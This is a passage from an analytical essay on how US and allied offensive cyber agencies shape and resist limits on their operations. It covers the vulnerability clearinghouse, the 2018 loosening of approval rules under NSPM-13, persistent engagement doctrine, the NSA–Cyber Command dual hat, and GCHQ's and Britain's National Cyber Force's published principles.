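The two could conflict, because the clearinghouse collects details of serious flaws before makers have repaired them, and one of its members, the NSA, breaks into foreign networks. An NSA operator who saw a report could in principle use the flaw before it was fixed, though nobody has produced evidence that this happens. Shortly after the launch, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the White House had not explained which rules would govern information sharing. A published ban on using submitted flaws in operations would barely constrain the NSA if it has no plans to do so, and it would give companies a reason to participate. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out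 that the system depends on companies' trust.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports a concern that a single store of unrepaired flaws would itself be an attractive target, which recalls the Shadow Brokers. The law firm also describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary government access to advanced AI models with a mandatory NSA review. The review would give the NSA an early look at the models most capable of finding zero-days, while the agency continued to run the secretariat that handles the government's decisions about those flaws.

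## Persistent engagement and the loosening of approval rules

The VEP determines which tools American agencies may keep. Separate rules set out who must approve their use, and in 2018 the US government relaxed those rules considerably. The people who influenced the UN texts left little evidence of their role, but here serving commanders complained publicly about their lack of authority, and two former senior officials later described the arguments inside the government.

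### Review under the 2012 directive

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following June. The directive dealt almost entirely with effects operations, meaning those that disrupt or damage systems, and did not change the existing procedures for espionage. The NSA could therefore keep copying data from foreign networks under its older rules, while Cyber Command had to go through a White House review before it could carry out an effects operation.

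The president personally had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Officials also had to get consent from countries where they expected effects, unless an exception applied, such as when the president had approved military action without that consent. The White House had some reason to be careful, since Stuxnet had spread to many thousands of computers outside the Iranian plant it damaged.

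Suppose Cyber Command wanted to disable the servers of a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. The defense secretary would submit the plan, and a White House working group would circulate it among the departments. The CIA might object that it was reading the company's email and would lose its access. The State Department might point out that one server was in the Netherlands. If the group could not agree, the plan would go to the departments' deputy heads, then to cabinet members and, if necessary, to the president. No department had a formal veto, but each could prolong the discussion, and the operators might lose their access before it ended.

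### The attack on Islamic State media

In 2016 Cyber Command set up a task force to attack the Islamic State group's online propaganda. General Paul Nakasone, who later ran the command, led the task force when its main operation, Glowing Symphony, began that November. Operators had used phishing emails to get into administrators' accounts and found that much of the group's media network depended on about ten accounts and servers. They deleted files, changed passwords and locked the administrators out.

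Before the attack, US agencies disagreed over whether to warn the host countries. The CIA, the FBI and the State Department favoured a warning. They relied on those governments for intelligence, police work and diplomatic support, so they had more to lose than the Pentagon from offending them. An ally that discovered an American intrusion by itself might be less willing to help the next time the FBI asked.

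Ash Carter, defense secretary at the time, gave a harsher account in a 2017 essay on the campaign. He wrote that when Cyber Command did produce something useful, the intelligence agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent its use", arguing that it would interfere with their collection. He said this would have been understandable if the agencies had been supplying a steady stream of usable intelligence, but that they were not.

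Much of the resistance to these operations therefore came from other agencies that also break into foreign networks. A SIGINT agency or the CIA can have reason to defend a slow approval process, because delay protects its own access to those networks. This makes the agency-interest explanation harder to apply than it would be if all of a country's offensive agencies wanted the same thing.

Carter blamed the review, but he also complained that the command never really produced effective weapons or techniques against the group. According to assessments published in 2020 by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, Glowing Symphony was a success but was difficult to coordinate with other agencies. Faster approval would have helped, but the command was also new and needed experience.

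### A doctrine from inside the command

While the departments argued, people in and around Cyber Command were developing a case for operating continuously. Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, was a scholar in residence at the command for a time. Michael Fischerkeller worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre. Emily Goldman ran the staff group that wrote for the head of Cyber Command and the NSA, and she led the team that drafted the command's 2018 vision statement. The three later published a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022).

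Fischerkeller and Harknett start by arguing that deterrence is weak in cyber conflict. A government deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, and the threat has worked if nothing happens. But networks connect rivals constantly, and new flaws give intruders new openings every week. A hostile state can therefore make many small gains, such as stolen designs or a politician's leaked emails, that don't justify a war individually but may matter a great deal together. Fischerkeller and Harknett concluded that a government that holds its forces in reserve for a major attack will slowly lose ground, so it has to contest its adversaries continuously. Cyber Command calls this persistent engagement.

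The command published its vision in March 2018, under Admiral Michael Rogers. Schneider (2019), in *Persistent Engagement*, quotes its promise to operate "globally, as close as possible to adversaries and their operations". In September the Pentagon adopted a new strategy with a related idea, "defend forward". This means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside American networks, even when it falls below the level of armed conflict. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s Updated Cyber Strategy Focuses on ‘Assertively Defending’ U.S. Interests* (2018) noted that the strategy called for more cyber activity in peacetime as well as in war.

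Commanders normally carry out the Pentagon's strategy, and Fischerkeller describes persistent engagement as the command's way of doing so. But the command published its vision about six months before the strategy appeared. That timing is consistent with the command having supplied the concept, but does not prove it, because the two staffs may have exchanged drafts, or officials in the secretary's office could have reached the same view on their own.

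General Nakasone took over in May 2018 and became the doctrine's best-known advocate. In a 2019 article for *Joint Force Quarterly*, a military journal, he wrote that the country must "take this fight to the enemy", as it does in other kinds of conflict. In 2020, he and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer made the case to civilian readers in *Foreign Affairs*.

Schneider reads the vision mainly as an argument against the Obama administration's reliance on deterrence and norms. She points out that the Pentagon had spent years building cyber units, including the 133 teams, without expanding their authority to match. An organization with thousands of trained people and few permitted operations has an obvious motive to question the rules. But she also lists attacks the earlier policy had failed to prevent: Iranian operations against American banks, the theft of federal personnel files, North Korea's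 destruction of data at Sony Pictures and Russian intrusions into military networks. An official with no stake in Cyber Command could have concluded from that list that the policy wasn't working.

The doctrine depends on the assumption that operations below the level of armed conflict seldom lead to it. Critics including James Miller, Neil Pollard and Max Smeets thought its advocates were too confident about this. Schneider finds that war games, survey experiments and large datasets mostly support the advocates, since people tend to react less strongly to cyber operations than to other attacks. She adds a counterexample from May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in response to Hamas hackers.

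A harder problem is telling whether persistent engagement has failed. Schneider says the vision doesn't rank threats or set a clear measure of success. If attacks on the United States fall, Cyber Command can credit its operations, and if they rise, it can ask for more of them. The doctrine therefore suits the command, which can use it to justify more operations in either case. Russia's SolarWinds operation took place two years after the new doctrine was introduced, and Chinese hackers entered American utilities and telephone companies while Cyber Command was practising it, but those intrusions might have been worse without it.

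### Delegated authority

President Trump and Congress changed the rules within a few days of each other in August 2018. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 confirmed that secret military cyber operations can count as "traditional military activity", which does not need the formal presidential finding that covert action requires. American law defines covert action as an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. Before the act, lawyers could argue that an unacknowledged operation outside a war zone was covert action, which would have required a finding and given the CIA a claim to the work.

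Another provision authorized Cyber Command to act in foreign networks if the president or the defense secretary determined that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran was conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the United States, including attempts to influence elections.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified, replaced PPD-20 the same week. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that the memorandum allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a news service for government contractors, describes the result as authority to start operations without first getting White House approval.

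The planned attack on the Russian company could now be part of a whole campaign against Russian election interference that the president approves in advance, with limits on its targets and effects. The secretary, or a commander acting for him, could then approve each operation within those limits. The CIA would still hear about the plan and could still object, but it would be asking someone to stop an authorized operation, whereas under PPD-20 it only had to keep the command from getting permission.

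The first well-known operation under the new rules closely resembled this example. Around the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that had posted political messages while posing as Americans.

Delegation also reduced what politicians knew. The Pentagon must tell the congressional armed services committees about sensitive cyber operations, but it can wait up to 48 hours after they happen. The administration did not let members of Congress read NSPM-13 until 2020. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that Cyber Command had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's power grid under the new authorities, and that officials believed Trump had not been briefed in detail. Trump denied the story.

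### Who objected, and what Biden changed

John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and pushed the memorandum through. That September he told reporters that cyber forces would have more options against states such as China and Russia, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases New Cyber Strategy Easing Rules On Offensive Operations*. In his 2020 memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, Bolton wrote that the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and others wanted to keep a "stranglehold" on the Pentagon. He also wrote that the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House, and irritated everyone else by refusing to compromise.

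Bolton's account needs some caution because he disliked the old rules and enjoyed blaming bureaucrats. But he also criticized the side he was helping, and his description of the intelligence agencies matches that of Carter, who had served a president of the other party. Together, Bolton and Carter name departments on opposite sides of a limit and describe a decision that mostly favoured the military. Both are missing from the history of the UN norms.

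The Biden administration reopened the question in 2022 with a review across the departments. The State Department reportedly wanted more say over operations that touched computers in third countries, much the same issue as in 2016. That November the news site CyberScoop reported that Biden was about to approve a revision that would leave most of the Pentagon's authority in place. The revised rules are classified too. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) kept defending forward, a policy introduced under the previous administration, as part of the department's approach.

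### Norms made by operations

Harknett and Fischerkeller argued for more operations and also claimed that operations can create norms. Fischerkeller makes this second argument in *Initiative Persistence and the Consequence for Cyber Norms*, a Lawfare article replying to Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University. The argument relies on tacit bargaining, in which rivals learn what each will tolerate from each other's actions, without negotiating.

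His examples come from the Cold War. Over about twenty years, the United States and the Soviet Union came to avoid using force directly against each other's troops or harassing each other's nuclear forces, though they had signed nothing that required this. When a tacit understanding came under strain, diplomats could intervene. In 1972, for example, the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea after dangerous encounters between their navies.

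Cyber Command might disrupt Russian election interference every time it appeared but never attack Russian hospitals. Russian officials could gradually infer that Washington will respond to election interference and regards hospitals as off limits. If they also wanted to avoid a wider conflict, they might start to observe the same boundary.

Fischerkeller concludes that the Defense Department is "far better positioned" than the State Department to build norms, because it can operate persistently and on a large scale. He gives diplomats an important but smaller role, including resolving the disagreements that operations expose. He suggests that the practice might eventually become customary international law.

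This is an unusually direct claim that operators should do part of the diplomats' job. It comes from a researcher at a Pentagon-funded centre, and it would make every additional operation a contribution to the rules. Fischerkeller can fairly reply that the Pentagon never rejected the UN's approach. The Pentagon promised in its 2018 strategy to reinforce the voluntary norms, and he quotes similar promises from three administrations.

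According to Fischerkeller, Lin objected that any country could use persistent engagement to advance the norms it prefers. Lin therefore suggested that the United States state exceptions to the doctrine, or do something with the same effect, so that its operations would support the norms its diplomats were promoting.

Fischerkeller thinks the exceptions would be redundant, because commanders already have to follow national policy on norms. He concedes much of Lin's larger point. He expects other states to compete persistently too, and says a Chinese equivalent of the command's vision should not be a shock and need not cause alarm. He answers that the superpowers also had opposed values and still reached understandings.

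The Cold War comparison supports his argument less than he needs it to. Each superpower could usually see where the other's troops were and knew whose they were, but hidden access to a network doesn't offer that clarity. The fear of nuclear war also gave both sides a strong reason to stay away from unclear boundaries, while the penalty for a cyber operation that goes slightly too far is usually small.

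Tacit bargaining can also produce a bad rule. Under the theory, Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities is a Chinese proposal that states may prepare to disrupt each other's infrastructure. If *The New York Times* was right about the Russian grid, American operators were making a similar proposal in 2019. Two rivals that both keep such access could settle into a stable norm that permits it, which would leave civilians on both sides exposed.

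### What secret practice can establish

Intelligence agencies may have been creating norms this way long before Cyber Command had a theory about it. In *The Unexpected Norm-Setters* (2020), cyber governance scholar Ilina Georgieva argued that researchers focus on diplomats and overlook how the agencies' regular practice establishes what states come to expect and accept.

One of her cases is Territorial Dispute, a set of NSA scripts that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. NSA operators ran the scripts on a computer they had just entered, to find out whether another state's hackers were already there. Researchers at CrySyS Lab in Budapest later found that the scripts contained signatures for about 45 groups. When a signature matched, the operator saw a short instruction, such as to seek help at once or to pull back.

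The scripts show that the NSA regarded meeting a rival on a third party's computer as routine and had a procedure for it. If other services behave similarly, they have informal rules for such encounters that diplomats did not negotiate and in which the computers' owners have no part.

But the leaked scripts are better evidence of one agency's practice than of a norm. A norm requires several parties to share an expectation, and the scripts do not show that Russian or Chinese services knew about the NSA's procedure or felt bound to do the same. NSA operators also had a selfish reason to withdraw, because a rival who noticed them might copy their tools or expose the operation.

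Lawyers also object to treating such practice as a source of customary law because it is secret. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, commented that practice can hardly help form a general customary rule until somebody discloses it. Other governments cannot accept or reject conduct they don't know about, and an agency that hides what it does is not claiming a right to do it.

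The objection only slightly weakens Georgieva's argument, which is about expected behaviour and does not require a legal rule. It is a more serious problem for Fischerkeller's hope that operations will lead to customary law. The United States publishes its doctrine but keeps most of its operations secret, so other governments can respond only to the general policy and the few operations that become public. Leaks and public accusations add to the usable record, but they disproportionately reveal operations that went wrong.

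### The 2026 strategies

The second Trump administration has gone further in the same direction. In December 2025, Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported, citing four people familiar with the plans, that the White House would re-examine NSPM-13. The White House does not seem to have announced the outcome. On 6 March 2026 the administration released its national cyber strategy, which promised to disrupt threats before they reach American networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) points out that each of the strategy's six pillars resembles earlier government policy.

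Sutton (2026) told the House in April that her office was writing a matching Pentagon strategy. In early September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that the strategy, the department's first overall cyber strategy since 2023, would probably come out within days. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the strategy yet, so its likely content has to be inferred from officials' previews.

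In those previews, officials say they want cyber operations to become part of ordinary military planning, so that a commander would plan an airstrike and the disruption of an enemy's communications together. According to Otto, Sutton told a conference on 22 September that cyber was no longer just a tool for countering other hackers. Officials cite the 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as a model. Trump and others attributed power cuts during the raid to a cyberattack, though experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them.

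This would change approval as well as tactics. If planners include a cyber operation in a military campaign, the president presumably approves it with the rest of the campaign, and other departments have less chance to review it separately. Persistent engagement justified frequent small operations in peacetime. The new emphasis adds larger ones at the start of a war, which require operators to gain access long beforehand.

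### Private firms as operators

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that Trump signed on 12 August, extends offensive work to companies. It sets up a programme in which vetted American firms may, under government control, break into the networks of foreign criminal groups to gather information or cause effects. The Pentagon does not run the programme. One director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must coordinate with each other, review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a firm can act. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

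A bank that has lost money to an overseas ransomware gang could sign a commercial agreement with a participating firm and give it the technical evidence from the attack. The firm would use it to propose an operation, such as wiping the gang's servers. If the two directors agreed, the firm would carry out the operation on the government's behalf. It would have to stop and report if it found it had hit an American's computer by mistake. The government may also require the firm to deposit at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract.

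The programme targets criminals, but the line between criminals and states is loose. Officials are to assume that a group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* notes that this definition can include gangs with state support. Russia might well regard an attack on a gang that works with the FSB as an American operation against one of its own assets. Because the firm acts under government direction, Washington could not easily deny responsibility.

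The two directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 9 September that the Justice Department was still working through the rules, while the FBI wanted to carry out disruption operations more often. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether it succeeds. One of the harder questions is how the programme will avoid disrupting Cyber Command's or the NSA's own operations. The memorandum requires the departments to coordinate on this, but the specifics are in a classified annex.

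The programme gives more people a reason to oppose limits on cyber operations. Participating firms will have staff and contracts that depend on permission to break into foreign networks. They would lose business under a treaty or a strict reading of sovereignty that required consent from host countries. Unlike Cyber Command, they can lobby Congress freely and donate to campaigns through their executives and political committees.

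The effect on Homeland Security may be more important. According to Bolton, the department tried to keep control over the Pentagon's operations in 2018. It also sits on the VEP's review board, where its main interest has been protecting networks. Now one of its officials will approve offensive operations, and the firms carrying them out may want zero-days. The department still has its defensive duties, but it will no longer represent only defenders in arguments about limits.

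### Threats, politicians and the command

Military leaders were openly frustrated before the rules changed in 2018. In February Admiral Rogers told senators that nobody had directed him to disrupt Russian election interference at its source. At his confirmation hearing two days later, General Nakasone said of America's adversaries, "They don't fear us." The command published its vision the same month. By August the government had given the Pentagon much of what Carter had found missing two years earlier, and Bolton's memoir shows that the Pentagon had fought other departments for it. An offensive agency's wish to escape a limit is better documented here than in any of the UN talks.

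But Russia had also interfered in the 2016 presidential election, and members of both parties wanted a stronger response. The House approved the 2019 defence act by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. These votes covered the whole defence budget, not just its cyber provisions, but they do not suggest that many legislators found those provisions intolerable. There was also a new president, who reversed many of Obama's policies, and his national security adviser from April 2018 wanted looser rules.

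The command had also wanted more freedom under Obama but did not get it, so new leaders and the Russian operation probably explain the timing of the change better than its lobbying does. The command seems to have had more influence over what replaced the old policy. When politicians started looking for an alternative to deterrence, the command already had one, with a name, a theory and a set of published articles supporting it.

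The Biden review is in some ways a better test. The new administration's outlook was closer to Obama's, and the State Department wanted tighter rules, but the Pentagon reportedly kept most of its authority. The Pentagon's influence could explain this, especially since a department rarely gives back a power it has started to use. Another possible explanation is that Biden's advisers believed the operations of 2018 and 2020 had helped protect elections. We would need the classified record to tell these explanations apart.

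The command is a less likely cause of the 2026 changes. It had gone almost a year without a confirmed leader when the national strategy appeared, and its new head, General Rudd, was a special operations officer with no direct cyber experience, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* notes. The August memorandum gave new powers to other departments and companies. Political leaders who favour offensive operations can evidently expand them without much pressure from the military.

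Japan is a useful comparison because it had little offensive capability to protect. In May 2025 its parliament passed a law that lets the police and the armed forces enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. Japanese leaders were responding to many of the same threats as the Americans, which supports the state-interest explanation for acting outside one's own networks. But the law normally requires an independent commission to approve such an operation beforehand. The threats therefore explain a government's decision to disrupt attackers at their source better than they explain why the United States also removed so much of the outside review.

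## Cases where offensive agencies held back or accepted limits

By 2018 Cyber Command's leaders were asking for more freedom to attack, but in the command's early years they had sounded much more cautious. Erica Lonergan, of Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, tried to explain that caution in *Emerging technology and the cult of the offensive*, which appeared in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2024. (Under her earlier name, Borghard, she also co-wrote the article on why there are no cyber arms control agreements.)

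Her title refers to a theory from the 1980s. Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and other political scientists argued that armies tend to prefer attack even when defenders have the advantage, as European general staffs did in 1914. Attacking lets officers plan a war on their own terms, and it helps them justify larger budgets and more independence from civilians. If the theory held for cyberspace, the generals running a new command with offensive teams should have pressed to use them from the start.

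Lonergan examined more than a decade of public statements by senior officers about when and how the military should use cyber force. Her sources include confirmation hearings, annual testimony to Congress, conference speeches and interviews. The officers include the first three heads of Cyber Command, commanders from the individual services, and three heads of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces and oversaw Cyber Command until 2018.

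She found that many of these leaders were restrained in the early years and sceptical about cyber offence. At his confirmation hearing in April 2010, for example, General Alexander told senators that the new command was meant to protect the military's own information systems, not to militarize cyberspace. Weeks later he said publicly that he was open to discussing Russia's treaty proposals.

Lonergan argues that two other communities weakened the military's usual preference for attack. One was signals intelligence, where officers learn to stay hidden and keep their access. Alexander had made his career in Army intelligence, and his successor, Admiral Rogers, in Navy cryptology. The other was the nuclear community, whose officers think about deterrence and escalation and expect the president to decide when to use their weapons. In a 2023 War on the Rocks article, Emerson Brooking and Lonergan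 describe how early ideas about cyber deterrence borrowed from Cold War nuclear theory. An officer who thinks of a cyberattack as similar to a nuclear strike will want to hold it in reserve. According to Lonergan, both communities continued to influence leaders' statements even after the command became more independent and adopted more offensive strategies.

Speeches are imperfect evidence of what an agency wants. Stuxnet was already operating when Alexander reassured the senators, and an officer serving under Obama had good reason to repeat Obama's policy. The restraint also had limits. In March 2015 Rogers told senators that deterrence was not working and that the country should think about increasing its offensive capacity. Because the same officer ran both the command and the NSA, it is also hard to tell whether his caution came from his training or from his second job.

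There is some evidence of restraint in decisions too. In March 2011, as the United States prepared to bomb Libya, officials considered a cyberattack to disable the country's air defences. *The New York Times* later reported that some military officers were among those who balked, partly because they feared setting a precedent for Russia and China, a concern diplomats usually raise. They also doubted that operators could prepare the attack in time, which is a practical objection and not a sign of restraint.

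### Intelligence gain and loss

A SIGINT agency has reason to oppose attacks that would deprive it of intelligence. Before an effects operation, officials weigh what it would achieve against the intelligence that would be lost, a judgement known as intelligence gain/loss.

Suppose the NSA has been reading the email of a foreign army's supply headquarters for two years, and Cyber Command proposes to wipe the headquarters' servers during a crisis. The attack might delay deliveries by three days, but the NSA would no longer be able to read the email. The army's technicians would also examine the damaged servers and might find the NSA's software, which could end the agency's access to other networks where it used the same software.

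If a software update will end the NSA's access to a network next week, an attack that ends it sooner loses little intelligence, so the agency has no strong reason to object. If the access might last another five years, the agency will probably oppose the attack. The benefit of an attack is usually immediate and easy to describe to a minister, while nobody can say exactly what the uncollected emails would have contained. This disadvantage in the argument gives intelligence collectors another reason to favour a slow approval process.

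The NSA and Cyber Command also share equipment. Mark Pomerleau, a defence reporter, told ThreatBeat that Cyber Command often relies on infrastructure built for intelligence missions, and that using it for military operations can undermine those missions. If a defender traces an attack to a rented server that the NSA also uses for spying, the agency may have to abandon the server and anything connected to it.

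In 2008, American commanders in Iraq wanted to shut down a web forum that they believed extremists were using to plan attacks on their troops. But the CIA and the Saudi government had set up the forum to uncover terrorist plots. *The Washington Post* reported in 2010 that military specialists dismantled it over the CIA's objections and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. A counterterrorism official told the paper that intelligence was lost and that the terrorists moved to other sites. The CIA has often carried out sabotage itself, but here it argued for restraint to protect a source of intelligence. Intelligence agencies resisted the 2016 operation against Islamic State media for the same reason.

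### What the dual hat hides

Under the "dual hat", one officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command and makes the gain/loss decision when they disagree over whether to attack a target or keep collecting intelligence from it (C4ISRNET). *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* (Chesney 2017) considers what would happen if the government split the two posts without another way to settle these disputes. Cyber Command could still attack later if the NSA kept collecting, but an attack would usually take the target offline or alert its owner to the intrusion, and the NSA could not reverse that. Cyber Command would therefore win most disputes, unless the NSA's director learned of the plan in time to have someone more senior stop it.

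A neutral replacement is hard to find because the defense secretary is responsible for the command and the Director of National Intelligence represents the collectors. A committee deciding by majority vote would favour whichever side had more members, so Chesney suggests it would need equal votes for the two sides and a third party, such as the national security adviser.

Chesney was responding to a 2017 audit in which GAO collected the Pentagon's views on the arrangement. Staff from the NSA and the command told the auditors that the dual hat increased tension between the two bodies because their missions were not always compatible. MeriTalk took the audit as a warning that the command's priorities might prevail over the NSA's. Chesney notes that others believe the arrangement favours collection instead. The audit is not enough to decide between these views, because GAO published little of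 its evidence and apparently did not consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The auditors also reported that the command's heavy use of NSA tools made exposure more likely, which was a sensitive point a year after the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools.

People around the command have also disagreed about the dual hat. Major General Charles Moore, then the command's director of operations, told reporters that sharing a commander had let the two organizations act quickly and precisely during the 2018 midterm elections. Schoka (2019), who was serving at the command, argued for ending the arrangement in *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace*, and had to submit the article to three organizations for review before publishing it. According to CyberScoop, some of the command's architects had meant it to be an extension of the NSA and thought it had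 grown far beyond that.

The dual hat may also hide disagreement about limits. An NSA director with no other job might tell the White House that a ban on sabotaging foreign telephone networks would help the agency, because American attacks would no longer ruin its access to those networks. A director who also leads Cyber Command has to weigh that benefit against the command's plans, and outsiders see only the resulting position. If different people held the two posts, they could give the president different advice about the same treaty.

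General Rudd's reorganization of the NSA could also affect these decisions. He wants the agency's intelligence to reach battlefields faster, Matishak reports, and one of the five new centers will handle combat support. An agency organized around military users may object less when they want to use its access for an attack, though outsiders can't yet know whether this is happening.

### GCHQ's defence of the lawyers

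Some European officials have complained that legal limits make their operators ineffective. In 2019 Elanor Boekholt-O'Sullivan, then head of the Dutch military's cyber command, said that lawyers were "blocking the cyber experts' imagination, improvisation, and creativity", according to Lawfare. In July 2024 an anonymous European intelligence official made a similar argument in the online magazine *Binding Hook*, describing an agency that is allowed to collect foreign intelligence but not to take information from its own citizens' computers. If Chinese or Russian hackers route an attack through one of those computers, the agency cannot follow them. Changing the law may take years, while the hackers can change their methods in days.

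GCHQ's director of legal affairs, Shehzad Charania, and a GCHQ deputy director identified only as Neil M. replied publicly. According to The Record's *GCHQ*, they wrote that oversight is "a key part of what grants intelligence agencies their license to operate". They added that it gives operators the confidence to do their work rather than impeding them.

This is a real defence of constraint by a SIGINT agency, but the law also gives GCHQ its powers. Breaking into a computer is normally a crime in Britain, so operators need legal authority to do their jobs without risking prosecution. Conrad Prince, a former senior British intelligence official, notes in the collection by MacColl and colleagues that a 1994 act explicitly authorized GCHQ to interfere with electromagnetic emissions. The two officials were therefore defending permissions as well as restrictions. They also did not really answer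 the anonymous official's example, in which the law did not account for how attackers behave.

Agencies can value a law and still resist making it stricter. American intelligence officials have repeatedly asked Congress to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications with help from American companies. But they have also warned that extra oversight would weaken the programme. Britain's agencies asked for lighter safeguards on some large datasets, and Parliament agreed when it amended the country's surveillance law in 2024.

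Duroy, in *The Intelligence Community as a Normative Actor*, reads such interventions more critically. She argues that once leaks had made silence impractical, intelligence agencies began publicly interpreting international law in ways that legitimized policies they already preferred. Over time, this changes what others take the law to mean. Her argument fits much of the debate about sovereignty in cyberspace. But an interpretation that suits an agency can still be correct, and when an agency justifies itself in legal terms, critics can hold it to them.

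The best test of a rule is whether it has ever stopped an operation the agency wanted. GCHQ may have many such cases, but it has not published them, so we can't judge from its officials' statement how much the law restricts the agency.

### Britain's published principles

The National Cyber Force promises that its operations will be accountable, precise and calibrated. "Accountable" means they follow domestic and international law and national values. "Precise" means operators time and target them carefully. "Calibrated" means staff assess the likely impact, including the risk of escalation, and respond if circumstances change.

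The principles leave the force wide discretion. They list no forbidden targets, and the force says that destructive operations remain an option when they are the best solution. Because the force does not normally acknowledge its operations, the public cannot check whether a given operation was precise. It promises to follow international law as Britain understands it, so it can enter foreign networks in ways that would breach sovereignty under France's published position.

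Still, a serving National Cyber Force official, writing as "DW" in the same collection, expects the principles to restrict future operations and argues that Britain should replace precision with proportionality. An operation designed for one exact target must start again if it misses, and the target's owner may fix the flaw within hours. DW would set limits on what is proportionate and let operators use AI tools that switch quickly to other suitable targets within those limits.

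DW also wants Britain to reconsider how far it may go in influencing foreign leaders. An operation might distort the information reaching a government so much that it adopts a policy it would otherwise have rejected. Under the current British view of international law, that could be unlawful intervention, and DW suggests that the government may need to change its legal and policy positions to use such methods. These are personal views about the 2030s, and DW insists that operations should not become indiscriminate. Still, the proposal suggests that the existing principles constrain the force, because there would be less reason to change them if they only described what it already wanted to do.

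Prince disagrees about the value of the constraints. He accepts that states with few limits have more options, but thinks democracies need to commit to responsible behaviour to win the "licence to operate" offensive capabilities at all. The GCHQ officials had used almost the same phrase. A secret agency depends on ministers, legislators and the public continuing to tolerate it, and a scandal could harm it far more than cancelling an operation would. On this view, an agency can support limits out of self-interest, though it will prefer ones that reassure the public while ruling out little that it values.

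The force also has practical reasons for restraint. It writes that repeatedly targeting the same adversary may sometimes only encourage that adversary to protect itself better. Prince reads this as a possible sign that the most relentless form of persistent engagement does not suit Britain, partly because the country has fewer people to carry it out.

### The disputed pause of 2025

Political leaders may overrule an agency's preferences. According to The Record's *Hegseth orders Cyber Command to stand down on Russia planning*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Cyber Command in late February 2025 to stop all planning against Russia, including offensive operations. Three anonymous sources said that he gave the order to General Haugh, who passed it to the command's director of operations. The order did not cover the NSA, which Haugh also ran. Baldor and Klepper (2025), in *Hegseth orders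 suspension of Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia*, reported that an American official had confirmed the pause and that it did not affect the CIA's operations.

The Pentagon denied that there had been a stand-down order, and a senior defence official told reporters that Hegseth had neither cancelled nor delayed any operation against malicious Russian targets (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Hegseth also reposted a CBS reporter's message saying that operations were continuing. But another Stars and Stripes article (2025) notes that the same report described a temporary pause on "some provocative offensive actions" before negotiations over the war in Ukraine. Officials told CBS News that the directive lacked detail and that work on strategy for future operations had never stopped.

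Don Bacon, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cyber operations, later said at a hearing that the pause had lasted one day and that such pauses were typical during negotiations. Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, called the Pentagon's denial "at least misleading". Laurie Buckhout, the Pentagon official testifying, did not comment on either statement, according to SC Media.

Hegseth may have ordered a short, loosely worded pause in some effects operations, and the Pentagon may then have denied only the broader claim that all planning had stopped. This is a guess, but it would reconcile most of the accounts. A pause would suggest that a defense secretary can halt an offensive command within days, without new legislation or public protest from its commander. It would also suggest that leaders treat espionage differently, since the NSA was exempt, according to the first report. They could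 offer Russia a break from sabotage while still reading its communications for intelligence they would need in the negotiations.

A command can easily accept a pause because the command keeps its staff, its tools and probably its access, and can resume operations when the defense secretary allows it. But a pause is a poor model for an agreement because the other side may be unable to confirm it. Months later, a Republican committee chair was still publicly contradicting the Pentagon's denial of a pause, so Russian officials could hardly have been sure that American operators had stopped.

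Presidents can also replace an agency's leader. Trump dismissed Haugh in early April 2025 without publicly giving a reason, and no public evidence connects the dismissal to the pause. Changing how the agencies are organised is harder. In December 2016 Obama said that the NSA and Cyber Command should have separate leaders, but the defence act he signed that month forbade a split until the Pentagon certified that the command was ready to operate independently. Trump's advisers revived the idea of a split before his second term, but one officer still leads both organisations.

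### Which limits each kind of agency would accept

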